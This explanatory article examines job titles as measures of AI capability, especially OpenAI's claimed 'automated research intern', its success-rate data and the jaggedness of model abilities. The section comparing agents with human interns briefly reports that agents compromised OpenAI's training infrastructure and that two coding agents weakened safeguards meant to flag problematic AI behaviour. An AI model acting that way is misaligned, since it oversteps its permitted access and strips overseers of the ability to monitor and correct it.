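# Job roles such as research intern or researcher as measures of AI capability

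## What it means to measure AI against a job

People who build, forecast or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often describe how capable a system is by comparing it to a human worker, such as an intern, an entry-level researcher or a remote employee. In *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a comparison is a job-role yardstick, meaning a statement that an AI system matches the people in a named job or at a named career level. Unlike a test score, which gives the number of problems a system solved, a job title relies on what readers already know about the people who do that job. This reliance accounts for much of the yardstick's appeal and for most of the disputes about it.

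### Tasks, jobs, levels and credentials

A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as fixing a bug or running an experiment. A job is a set of tasks held by one person, along with duties, relationships and responsibility. Economists divide work in a similar way. *The Future of Employment*, a study of which occupations computers might take over, describes routine occupations as consisting mainly of tasks with well-defined procedures.

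In AI research, a single job title can cover many kinds of work. To sort the work its researchers hand over to AI, OpenAI borrowed a six-phase scheme from the research group Epoch AI. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. A researcher may be responsible for a project through all six phases, while a task such as fixing a bug belongs to only one.

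A career level is a person's standing within a line of work, and it mostly indicates how much help that person needs and how far to trust their decisions. An intern and a senior researcher may run the same experiment, but the senior researcher probably chose it. A credential, such as a doctorate or a commercial driver's licence, is formal proof that someone has completed a course of training or passed an exam. It is evidence that the holder can do certain work, though some holders never do it. People mix these categories when they talk about AI. "PhD-level" refers to a credential, "intern" to a career level and "researcher" to a job.

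An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor, with limited human input. Given a bug report, an agent might read the code, attempt a repair, run the tests and try again. Agents made it plausible to compare AI with people in jobs, since a program that only answers questions can inform someone's work but doesn't carry it out.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which testers score AI systems. The human baseline is the group of people testers compare a system with, and the conditions those people work under. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two examples of how much the choice of people matters. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students, a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical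 Olympiad scored 90%. A model that scored 60% would beat the first baseline but not the second. On GPQA, a set of advanced questions in biology, chemistry and physics, people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80%, while people with PhDs in other sciences barely beat chance, even with Google and half an hour or more. A claim of "PhD-level" performance on GPQA therefore means little unless it specifies whether the PhDs were in the relevant field.

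### A goal, a description and a trigger

Companies use job roles to set dated goals for AI. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI (2025) said it planned to have AI research interns by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Staff, investors and rivals can learn from such a goal what the company is trying to build, and when the date arrives, anyone can ask whether the company has built it.

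Journalists use job titles to explain AI to the public. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* put the line "A colleague instead of a chatbot" above its account of OpenAI's plans. Readers who had never heard of an agent could understand that OpenAI wanted to build something that works alongside people and does more than reply to them.

Job roles also serve as triggers in safety policies, which commit a company to further precautions once its AI reaches a certain level. The 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a trigger that applies once a model could take over everything that "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" does for the company. By July 2026, Anthropic had raised the comparison from one junior employee to its whole staff of research scientists and engineers (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

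These uses need different degrees of precision. It matters little to a newspaper reader if "colleague" is only roughly right, and a company that misses a goal faces embarrassment. But where safeguards depend on the comparison, the wording must be exact enough for the company's staff to agree on whether a particular model has reached the level.

### From conversation to employment

People measured machines against humans in general before they measured them against workers. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. A machine could pass the test without doing anything useful. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes one version, the Loebner Prize's top award of $100,000 for a program that could fool half the judges over 30 minutes of free conversation.

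According to Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the answer to Turing's question now "looks like 'yes'". But a convincing conversation turned out to be weak evidence of wider ability. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* describes Turing's original test as insufficient to indicate human-level intelligence.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed the employment test. To pass it, AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do "acceptably". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the central passage of his proposal. Nilsson drew his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of job classifications. His sample of 22 included receptionist, computer programmer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal,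 geographer, and marriage and family counselor. A set of machines that could do 11 of them acceptably would score one half.

The result is a number on a scale, whereas Turing's test gave a pass or a fail. To calculate the number, someone has to list the jobs and decide what counts as acceptable work. Every job on the list counts equally, whether it employs a few thousand people or several million.

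Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult because nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" People do all of those jobs, so a machine that could not do them would fall short of the human level by definition. According to MIRI, he conceded that it would be enough to show that machines could do the jobs, even if employers had not replaced anyone, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear for other reasons, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

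That amendment left open how to demonstrate a capability that nobody had put to use. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, suggested listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. In effect, this makes the credential the measure instead of the job. MIRI admitted that the standard was a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams, but argued that a machine with general intelligence, near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train itself for each exam much faster than a person.

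MIRI also listed the employment test with other proposals, apparently in order of increasing difficulty. The coffee test came after the Turing test and requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee. The robot college student test came next and requires a robot to enrol at a university, take the classes and earn a degree. Nilsson's employment test, which covers a whole range of jobs, came last. MIRI leaned towards it as a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

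OpenAI adopted a related standard in its 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher bar than Nilsson's in one respect, because the machines have to do better than people and not just acceptably. OpenAI's definition is also based on economic value, whereas Nilsson counted job titles, so a geographer weighed as much as a retail salesperson. The charter contains neither a list of jobs nor a method for adding up that value.

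### Aschenbrenner's ladder

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a long essay that did much to popularise comparing AI models to people at different stages of life. He matched each successive OpenAI language model to the age at which its abilities would be impressive in a child. He rated GPT-2, from 2019, as roughly a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-3, from 2020, was an elementary schooler, with basic arithmetic and coherent paragraphs. GPT-4, from 2023, was a smart high schooler that could write and debug code and beat most high-school students on college entrance exams. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that by 2027 models would be as smart as PhDs or experts and able to do the work of an AI researcher.

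He granted that comparing AI with human intelligence was "difficult and flawed", and that GPT-4 was much better than high schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others. He used the ladder anyway because it helped readers picture what more computing power would make possible. He estimated that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would grow another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. Growth on that scale had taken the models from preschool level to high school level, so he expected another jump of the same size. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, pointed out that the comparison between GPT-4 and a high schooler is the baseline for his argument.

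At the top of his scale of AI capability, Aschenbrenner compared models to workers rather than students. He predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and completes projects that would take a person weeks. He thought that GPT-4 already had the raw ability for a good part of many people's jobs, but that it lacked knowledge of the company, like a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, as well as the ability to use a computer as a person does and to think about one problem for long. He supposed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or a fragment of one), or about 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week, while GPT-4 could make coherent use of only a few hundred.

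Calling an AI system a "drop-in" worker means that it can take over a worker's position and that nobody has to reorganise the work around it. Aschenbrenner expected that companies would have to make tedious changes to their procedures before weaker systems became useful, whereas an employer could give a drop-in worker an account and a project.

The comparison has narrowed since Nilsson, whose list included dishwashers and roofer's helpers. Aschenbrenner's worker does only what a person can do remotely, and the 2025 goals and triggers cover only AI research, at one or two career levels.

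### The case for the yardstick

The simplest argument for using job titles is that people understand them immediately. A manager who has supervised interns has a fair idea of what work to give one, how closely to check it, and what not to delegate. The manager couldn't work out any of this from a score of 60% on GPQA.

The main alternative to job roles as a shorthand for advanced AI is "AGI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued against using the term in an October 2025 livestream, after a viewer asked when AGI would happen. He called it "hugely overloaded" and said it was "much more useful" to state and define a goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had once imagined AGI as a single moment but had come to see intelligence as a curve, perhaps with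 many dimensions, on which machines have already passed people in several respects. If he is right, there is no natural point at which to announce AGI and people could argue over the term indefinitely, but a company can still describe one kind of system and set a date for it.

This argument depends mostly on the date and the definition. Altman said in the same session that OpenAI might be "totally wrong" and had missed goals badly before, and one virtue of the approach is that the public can see when it goes wrong. Vague terms also cause practical harm. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* describes high-school students who avoid certain fields because they think AGI will soon make those fields pointless, and chief executives who choose investments on the assumption that AI will improve faster than it plausibly can. OpenAI itself puts less emphasis on AGI in its new principles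 than in its charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

A job also requires many skills to work together, whereas single tasks have repeatedly turned out to have narrow solutions. MIRI recalled that in 1958 leading researchers thought a successful chess machine would reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor", but the programs that eventually beat the best human players could do little else. It is much harder to find a narrow solution for a whole job, because the worker has to notice the problem, choose a method, use the tools, recover from mistakes and explain the result.

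Testing the parts of a job separately can also overstate a system's ability. OpenAI observed of its own research that a failure at any one step can hold up the entire process. Suppose a project has six steps and an agent gets each one right nine times in ten, independently of the others. Six separate benchmarks would each show 90%, but the relevant figure for whether the agent can do the job is the share of projects it completes without an error, which is only about 53% (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

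People make many of the decisions that AI affects job by job. An employer deciding whether to fill a position needs to know whether an AI system could do the new employee's work. The blog essay *Beyond the Turing Test* frames the key question about AI as whether it can "hold down a job". A measure based on employment also matters to society as a whole because it bears directly on how people will earn a living. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's remark that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay.

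The same reasoning applies to risk. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, it could speed up the development of later AI, which might speed up development further, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A developer worried about this needs to know whether its systems could take over its researchers' work. It can't tell that from a benchmark score until someone has shown how the score relates to the work. If a threshold names the researcher's job, the people who have to decide are at least considering the right question.

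## OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

Unusually, OpenAI named a job, set a date by which its AI would match it, and published measurements when the date came. The significance of its claim to have built a research intern depends on what it meant by "intern", and its description of the intern changed between setting the goal and declaring it met.

### The October 2025 announcement

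In the October 2025 livestream, Altman and Pachocki presented the intern, due in September 2026, and the automated researcher, due in March 2028. Altman was cautious about the first goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as saying that OpenAI thought it "plausible" by the following September. The Information still highlighted Pachocki's "very specific prediction" of the two milestones, though it was much less specific about capability levels than about dates.

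OpenAI described the intern mainly by its effect on other people, saying it would use a lot of computing power to "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". The 2028 system would deliver larger research projects autonomously. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean doing original research from start to finish, rather than answering questions or writing code. Since an "AI researcher" is ordinarily a person, Pachocki had to clarify the name. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes him as saying the planned system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

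On this account, an intern contributes to somebody else's project, while a researcher runs one. Pachocki later distinguished the two systems by how long each can work mostly on its own. The two criteria usually coincide, because running a whole project takes weeks or months. But an agent could spend a week running experiments that somebody else designed, which is still an assistant's work. Another agent might come up with a good hypothesis in ten minutes, and that is the part of the job people most associate with researchers.

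### Two descriptions of an intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. By its definition, an intern of this kind "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. Every clause of this definition differs from the wording used in the livestream.

| | October 2025 | September 2026 |
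|---|---|---|
| Effect on researchers | Meaningful acceleration | Not in the definition |
| Computing power | A lot | Not in the definition |
| Kind of work | Unspecified | Well-defined research tasks |
| Supervision | Unspecified | Under human direction |
| Length of task | Unspecified | Up to a few days of a skilled researcher's time, for some tasks |

The largest change, in the first row, is from a test of results to a test of ability. OpenAI's 2025 goal required its researchers to work meaningfully faster. A system could meet the 2026 definition without speeding anyone up, for instance if people spent as long checking its work as they would have spent doing it themselves. Conversely, a tool that instantly completed lines of code might save researchers a good deal of time without ever carrying out a research task.

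Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI wrote that its findings fitted "the broader impression many of us have internally" that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. It also warned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as the individual measurements, because research has many bottlenecks. So the company believes it has also met the 2025 test, but it supported that belief with an impression and did not estimate how much faster its research now goes.

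Dropping the reference to computing power changes the described capability less, but it removes the original goal's useful hint that the intern would be expensive.

The other three rows are additions. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) treats them as qualifiers on which the claim depends: someone has already defined the task, a human is steering, and the work lasts days, not months. That is a fair reading, though most people would expect the first two of an intern anyway. The third makes the goal more demanding, because a system could speed up researchers by doing hundreds of five-minute jobs without ever completing a long one.

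The definition's timing is a better reason for suspicion than its content, because OpenAI published this wording in the same post as its verdict. A company is much less likely to fall short of a definition it words after seeing the results than of one it fixes before measuring anything. Gear Live made a related complaint, that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result.

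### What OpenAI measured by September

Many figures in the September report measure how much researchers use agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher by use relied on them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000 worth. The research organisation as a whole was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

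Use has kept growing since. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases the rate in its title on a trend fitted to the dollar values. In October the median was $2,400 a day, 62% above September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the 90th percentile had reached $23,000. OpenAI noted that part of that increase may come from a switch to more expensive models and from changes in how the agents run.

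Heavy use is some evidence that researchers find agents useful, but only weak evidence that OpenAI has built a research intern. OpenAI's staff do not personally pay list prices for the agents, and an agent that runs all night without making progress uses as many tokens as one that solves the problem.

The number of experiments is a little closer to a measure of research. Experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over the period, which would probably have led researchers to run more experiments even without agents.

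OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents produced by phase of research. In January, most went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. This matches OpenAI's description of the division of labour, in which people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

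The small share of tokens spent on planning fits the title of intern well, since interns don't usually set the research agenda. But the share mostly reflects which tasks researchers chose to hand over, and it may not mean that agents are unable to plan. Deciding what to work on takes few words even when a person does it, and a one-page plan can lead to 50,000 lines of code, so a token count will make planning look minor whoever does it.

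OpenAI's evidence on success rates bears most directly on the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier on a random 2% of conversations between January and July to judge whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. It excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose across the different task lengths, but agents still needed "significant human steering", particularly on complex work. In the last six months of the period, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

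The success rate on those tasks was therefore more than twice as high with human help as without it. If a definition includes "under human direction", successes with help presumably count. But someone who wants to know whether they can assign the work and leave for the day needs the rate without help.

### The November success rates

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which included how often agents succeeded without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%, up from 13%. EconoTimes also reports that between 1 August and 18 October the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

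The rate nearly tripled for longer tasks and doubled for shorter ones, which are large improvements in seven months. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the new percentages do not continue the series in the September report. The March and October figures are comparable with each other, at least in method.

They may not cover comparable tasks. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and the gap between the 79% success rate for monitoring and the 25% rate for coding gives an idea of how much that could matter. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, in equal amounts, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers then learned to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate would rise to almost 66% with no improvement in the agents.

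Changes in what researchers delegate could also have lowered the success rates. In September OpenAI observed that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work than before. Among tasks in the same length band, a shift towards easier tasks would have to be large to double the success rate by itself. Better models probably account for a good part of the rise, but OpenAI's figures do not show how much.

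The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably kept back many that they expected an agent to botch. Anthropic's measure of its own research avoids this problem because it is a share of the company's work, weighted by how long the work would take people, though it rests partly on ratings that Claude produced. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. A model can have a high success rate on delegated tasks while doing a small share of the total, so OpenAI's 46% does not mean that its agents do more of the work than Claude does at Anthropic.

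The November report also includes a measure closer to the original test of acceleration. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, alternatively, 30% of its computing power. Answers to hypothetical questions like this are not very reliable, and the respondents work at a company that sells the agents. Still, a researcher who would give up 40% of their team must think that agents speed up the work considerably.

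### What the definition leaves open

"Can carry out" might mean that a system succeeds nearly always, more often than not, or once in a while. OpenAI did not specify a success rate, and the right one depends on how easily someone can check the result. If an agent succeeds on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a researcher who can recognise a correct answer at a glance could run it three times and have about a 73% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.65³ ≈ 0.73). In practice they are not, because whatever caused the first failure may well cause another. And if checking takes an afternoon, three attempts of which two are probably wrong could take up more of the researcher's time than they save.

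The definition also doesn't limit how much direction a human can give. A researcher might remind the agent to use a different dataset, or might notice that the whole experiment tests the wrong thing and explain how to redesign it. Each counts as one intervention, though in the second case it is debatable whether the agent or the researcher carried out the task.

The definition also doesn't identify a sample of tasks. "Well-defined research tasks" could refer to monitoring training runs, where agents mostly succeed, or to inference code, where they mostly fail. Defining the task can be a large part of a researcher's work, and may be the hard part. For example, a vague worry that a model has got worse at arithmetic becomes a well-defined task only once someone has decided what to measure, on which version of the model, and what to compare the results with.

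The most demanding phrase in the definition is "a few days". Three days of a skilled researcher's time would be 24 hours, but the two bands for which EconoTimes and The Rundown AI report success rates end at eight hours, or one working day. Task length doubles from the first band to the second, and the October rate of unaided success falls from 46% to 35% between them, or by about a quarter. If it fell by the same proportion with each further doubling, it would be about 27% for tasks of 8 to 16 hours and 20% for tasks of 16 to 32 hours. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, so the true rates might be higher or lower.

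If OpenAI's agents succeed unaided on about one in five multi-day tasks, then its claim is true in the sense that they sometimes do such work alone, and do it more often with help. The claim would be false if "can carry out" meant what a manager usually means when saying it of an employee. Outsiders cannot easily settle this with their own tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models for the research group METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

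### Beside a human intern

OpenAI's September report gives no success rate for human interns on the same tasks, so it is hard to say whether 46% is good or bad for an intern. A new intern who finished nearly half of their half-day assignments without help might be doing rather well.

In some ways the system is clearly better than an intern. A researcher can run several agents at once, and The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four. Agents can also help with problems that require more experience than a new intern has. According to the September report, OpenAI staff said that agents excelled at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main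 internal help channels also declined, and to OpenAI's knowledge the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. Researchers would normally take such questions to an experienced engineer, and few would take them to an intern.

The word "intern" understates what OpenAI's most capable models can do, especially in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released a collection of new results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The word better describes how OpenAI's researchers use agents from day to day.

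The system falls short of the title in other ways. An internship in AI research commonly lasts about three months, often on a single project, and the intern is expected to know by the end why the project did or did not work. OpenAI's definition requires no work longer than a few days. Researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless work that an AI produces in quantity. A human intern may lack judgment too, but produces less work for the supervisor to review.

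Cost is another difference. At October's median of $2,400 a day, 250 working days of agent use would come to $600,000 at list prices, far more than an intern's salary. That figure covers several agents running at once and does not measure what the computing costs OpenAI.

The comparison with a human intern is least favourable on trust. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that agents had compromised it, and it paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. EconoTimes notes that in a separate incident report in October, the company said two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A manager who gives an intern access to a company's systems assumes that the intern will not compromise them or weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's definition includes human direction but does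 not require the system to stay within the limits people set for it.

In the interviews for the November report, researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models. This is consistent with the role of an intern, whose supervisor normally supplies the idea. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, however, interviewees said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. If agents now contribute ideas as well as code, they have begun some of the work that OpenAI reserved for its second milestone.

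### What would count as an automated researcher

OpenAI has described the 2028 system in more than one way. In 2025 it said the system would deliver larger research projects autonomously. In September 2026 it wrote of an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision" to make progress on deep learning and on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. These descriptions are partly compatible, since human researchers work autonomously and still have managers. But supervision can mean anything from a monthly meeting to hourly corrections. Unless OpenAI specifies how much supervision it means, it could announce success in 2028 with a system that differs from the intern only in the length of its tasks.

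A better test would follow OpenAI's own description of much of AI research as a process that aims to get a new improvement into one of its core models. Someone has to think of the improvement, build a way to measure it, write the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs and add the successful idea to a core training run. To show that it has an automated researcher, OpenAI would need examples in which the system did all of this, including choosing the problem, and the improvement remained in the finished model. Even a 100% success rate at coding and monitoring would not be enough, because people would still be deciding what to code and monitor.

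A few impressive examples would not be enough either, because anyone who runs thousands of agents for a year will have some successes. OpenAI would have to choose a set of projects in advance, let the system attempt them, and report the failures along with the successes. Since much human research fails, it would be fairer to compare the system's record with that of OpenAI's own researchers, on projects of similar size and with similar computing power, than to require that most projects succeed. The September report on the intern did not include such a human baseline.

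OpenAI would also need to record what people contributed. Pachocki's criterion, the length of time a system works mostly on its own, is useful because anyone with the logs can count the hours between interventions. But it works only when combined with a measure of quality. As The Rundown AI remarks of the existing figures, running time measures activity, and an agent could pursue a worthless idea for a month without asking for help. A record of who noticed that an approach was failing and who decided to drop it would be more informative, because a researcher has to make those decisions, while an intern by definition leaves them to a supervisor.

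The results would then have to stand up to checking, which can take a while. OpenAI released its mathematics results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. It made more corrections later in the month. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a computer can check a formal one. An improvement to a training method is harder to verify because someone may have to train another large model to test it, and few people outside the leading companies could afford to. OpenAI could partly make up for this by giving outside evaluators access to its project records.

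A missed deadline would also be hard to interpret. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI may have been unable to build one, or it may have decided to wait. OpenAI has written that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the benefits of automated research do not mean it should pursue such improvement rapidly. The same weekend as the intern announcement, Pachocki published a separate post that called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The two-week pause in July shows that the company will sometimes delay its own research.

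## Inferring other abilities from a job title

Most people who hear that an AI system is a research intern will assume a good deal more than OpenAI's definition promises. Interns who can run an experiment can usually also remember what they did yesterday, notice when a result is absurd and admit that they are stuck. The definition mentions none of these abilities. Readers infer them from the title, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

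1. People who do the tasks of a research intern usually have certain other abilities, such as noticing absurd results.
2. The AI system does the tasks of a research intern.
3. So the system probably has those other abilities too.

Inferring other abilities from a job title is an argument by analogy. Its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true, because the evidence about which abilities accompany the job's tasks comes entirely from people. The argument also needs the premise, which hardly anyone states, that abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people.

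In people, certain abilities tend to occur together. A research intern has spent about twenty years among other people, gone through school and university, and passed a hiring process meant to screen out careless applicants. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. A language model gets its abilities from a vast body of text and from further training on particular kinds of problems, which does not guarantee the same combination of abilities.

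Some abilities can be inferred from a job title more safely than others. Repairing a Python program requires being able to read Python in some sense, so it is reasonable to infer that an AI system that repairs one has that ability. But a system could complete many research tasks without ever admitting that it was stuck, so completing them doesn't show that it would. Even an ability that seems necessary for a task can be necessary only for the way humans do it. For example, a child must know the times tables to multiply six-digit numbers on paper, but a pocket calculator gets the same answers without them.

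### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a laboratory has 100 applicants for an internship, and 40 of them would notice, without a hint, that an experiment was measuring the wrong thing. The laboratory can't observe this ability directly, so it gives them all a coding test. Of the 40 who have the ability, 36 pass, and so do 6 of the other 60. A pass therefore raises the chance that an applicant has the ability from 40% to 86% (36 of 42), and a fail lowers it to 7% (4 of 58).

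The coding test contains no questions about experimental design, but passing it is evidence of that ability because applicants who can design experiments are nine times as likely to pass as those who can't (90% against 10%). The laboratory's starting estimate of 40% is equivalent to odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by nine gives 6 to 1, or about 86%.

Now suppose the laboratory gives the same test to 100 AI systems. Forty of them would notice the bad experiment, but each system has a 90% chance of passing whether or not it has that ability.

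| | Have the ability and pass | Lack the ability and pass | Chance of having the ability, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 86% |
| AI systems | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 40% |

A pass leaves the chance at 40%, the same as before the test, so it is no longer evidence of any ability besides coding. The test still measures the AI systems' coding well, and they code better than the applicants on average.

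The example makes the laboratory's task easier by assuming that somebody knows the starting figure of 40% for AI systems. The laboratory could estimate this figure for human applicants from previous years' interns, but it may have no such record for a new kind of AI system. Anyone who uses the human figure instead is relying on the analogy between humans and AI systems a second time.

### The bar exam

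The best-known dispute of this sort began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify. Eric Martínez re-analysed the figure and concluded that it was too high, largely because GPT-4 had been compared with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. GPT-4 ranked considerably lower against first-time candidates and lower still against people who had passed. Its essays were its weakest part.

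Martínez corrected the claim about how well GPT-4 did on the test. Even if the 90th percentile figure had been right, a good score might not mean the same for a language model as for a law graduate. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that exams written for people rest on unstated assumptions, for instance that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. A law graduate with a high score has probably learned to apply rules to unfamiliar facts, because few people could get the score any other way, but a model that has absorbed thousands of books of legal text might get it by drawing on memorised material.

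GPT-4's programming results show that the worry was justified. According to The Yale Review, the model did exceptionally well on one benchmark's problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier problems in training. If a human applicant did well on one year's problems, an employer could safely infer that the applicant could handle the next year's, but even this small inference failed for GPT-4.

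GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors are far better at both law and programming. The case is useful mainly because it separates two mistakes that are easy to confuse: using a poor human baseline to calculate a percentile, and assuming that the percentile predicts performance in legal work. Choosing a better baseline corrects only the first mistake.

### Jaggedness

Researchers call the unevenness behind these failures jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes AI models as jagged because they reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The term goes back to a 2023 study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, drew the boundary of what AI can do as an irregular line dividing tasks that people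 find about equally difficult.

Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* notes that in late 2024 some of the best models scored around 50% on GPQA, a benchmark of advanced science questions, yet struggled to tell from a picture whether two lines crossed once or twice. Toner suspected that her three-year-old would be able to do the line task within a year, and was confident that the child would not be able to answer the science questions. She singles out Aschenbrenner's ladder from preschooler to automated researcher as the clearest case of someone expecting this unevenness to disappear. The ladder places each model at a single level, but the 2024 models would have needed a high level for advanced science and a very low one for counting line crossings.

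Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people's abilities are uneven too, and their definition of jaggedness allows for it. They compare a model with the average of a human population on each task, and call the model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. A model can therefore be much worse or much better than people at everything without being jagged. Because jaggedness is defined relative to a human population, it measures fairly directly how misleading the analogy with people will be.

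Tasks for testing AI models can be chosen from a list of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, a list of practical skills such as writing and coding, or a list of what people use the models for. Practical skills come closest to a job description, but the lists can be long, and one European classification has about 14,000 skills.

The calculation starts by putting each score on a common scale. For a task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

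z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Extreme values are cut off at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one enormous strength does not swamp everything else. The set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index is their standard deviation, where z̄ is the mean of the z-scores and N the number of tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² ]

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, giving it a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. Its index for these two tasks is 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro had higher z-scores, 2.29 and 0.47, and a lower index, 0.91, so by this measure it was both stronger and more even across the two tasks.

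Two benchmarks are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. The baselines also differ, because the mathematics average comes from experts and the puzzle average from the general public. Comparing both scores with the general public would make Gemini 2.5 Pro look even more jagged.

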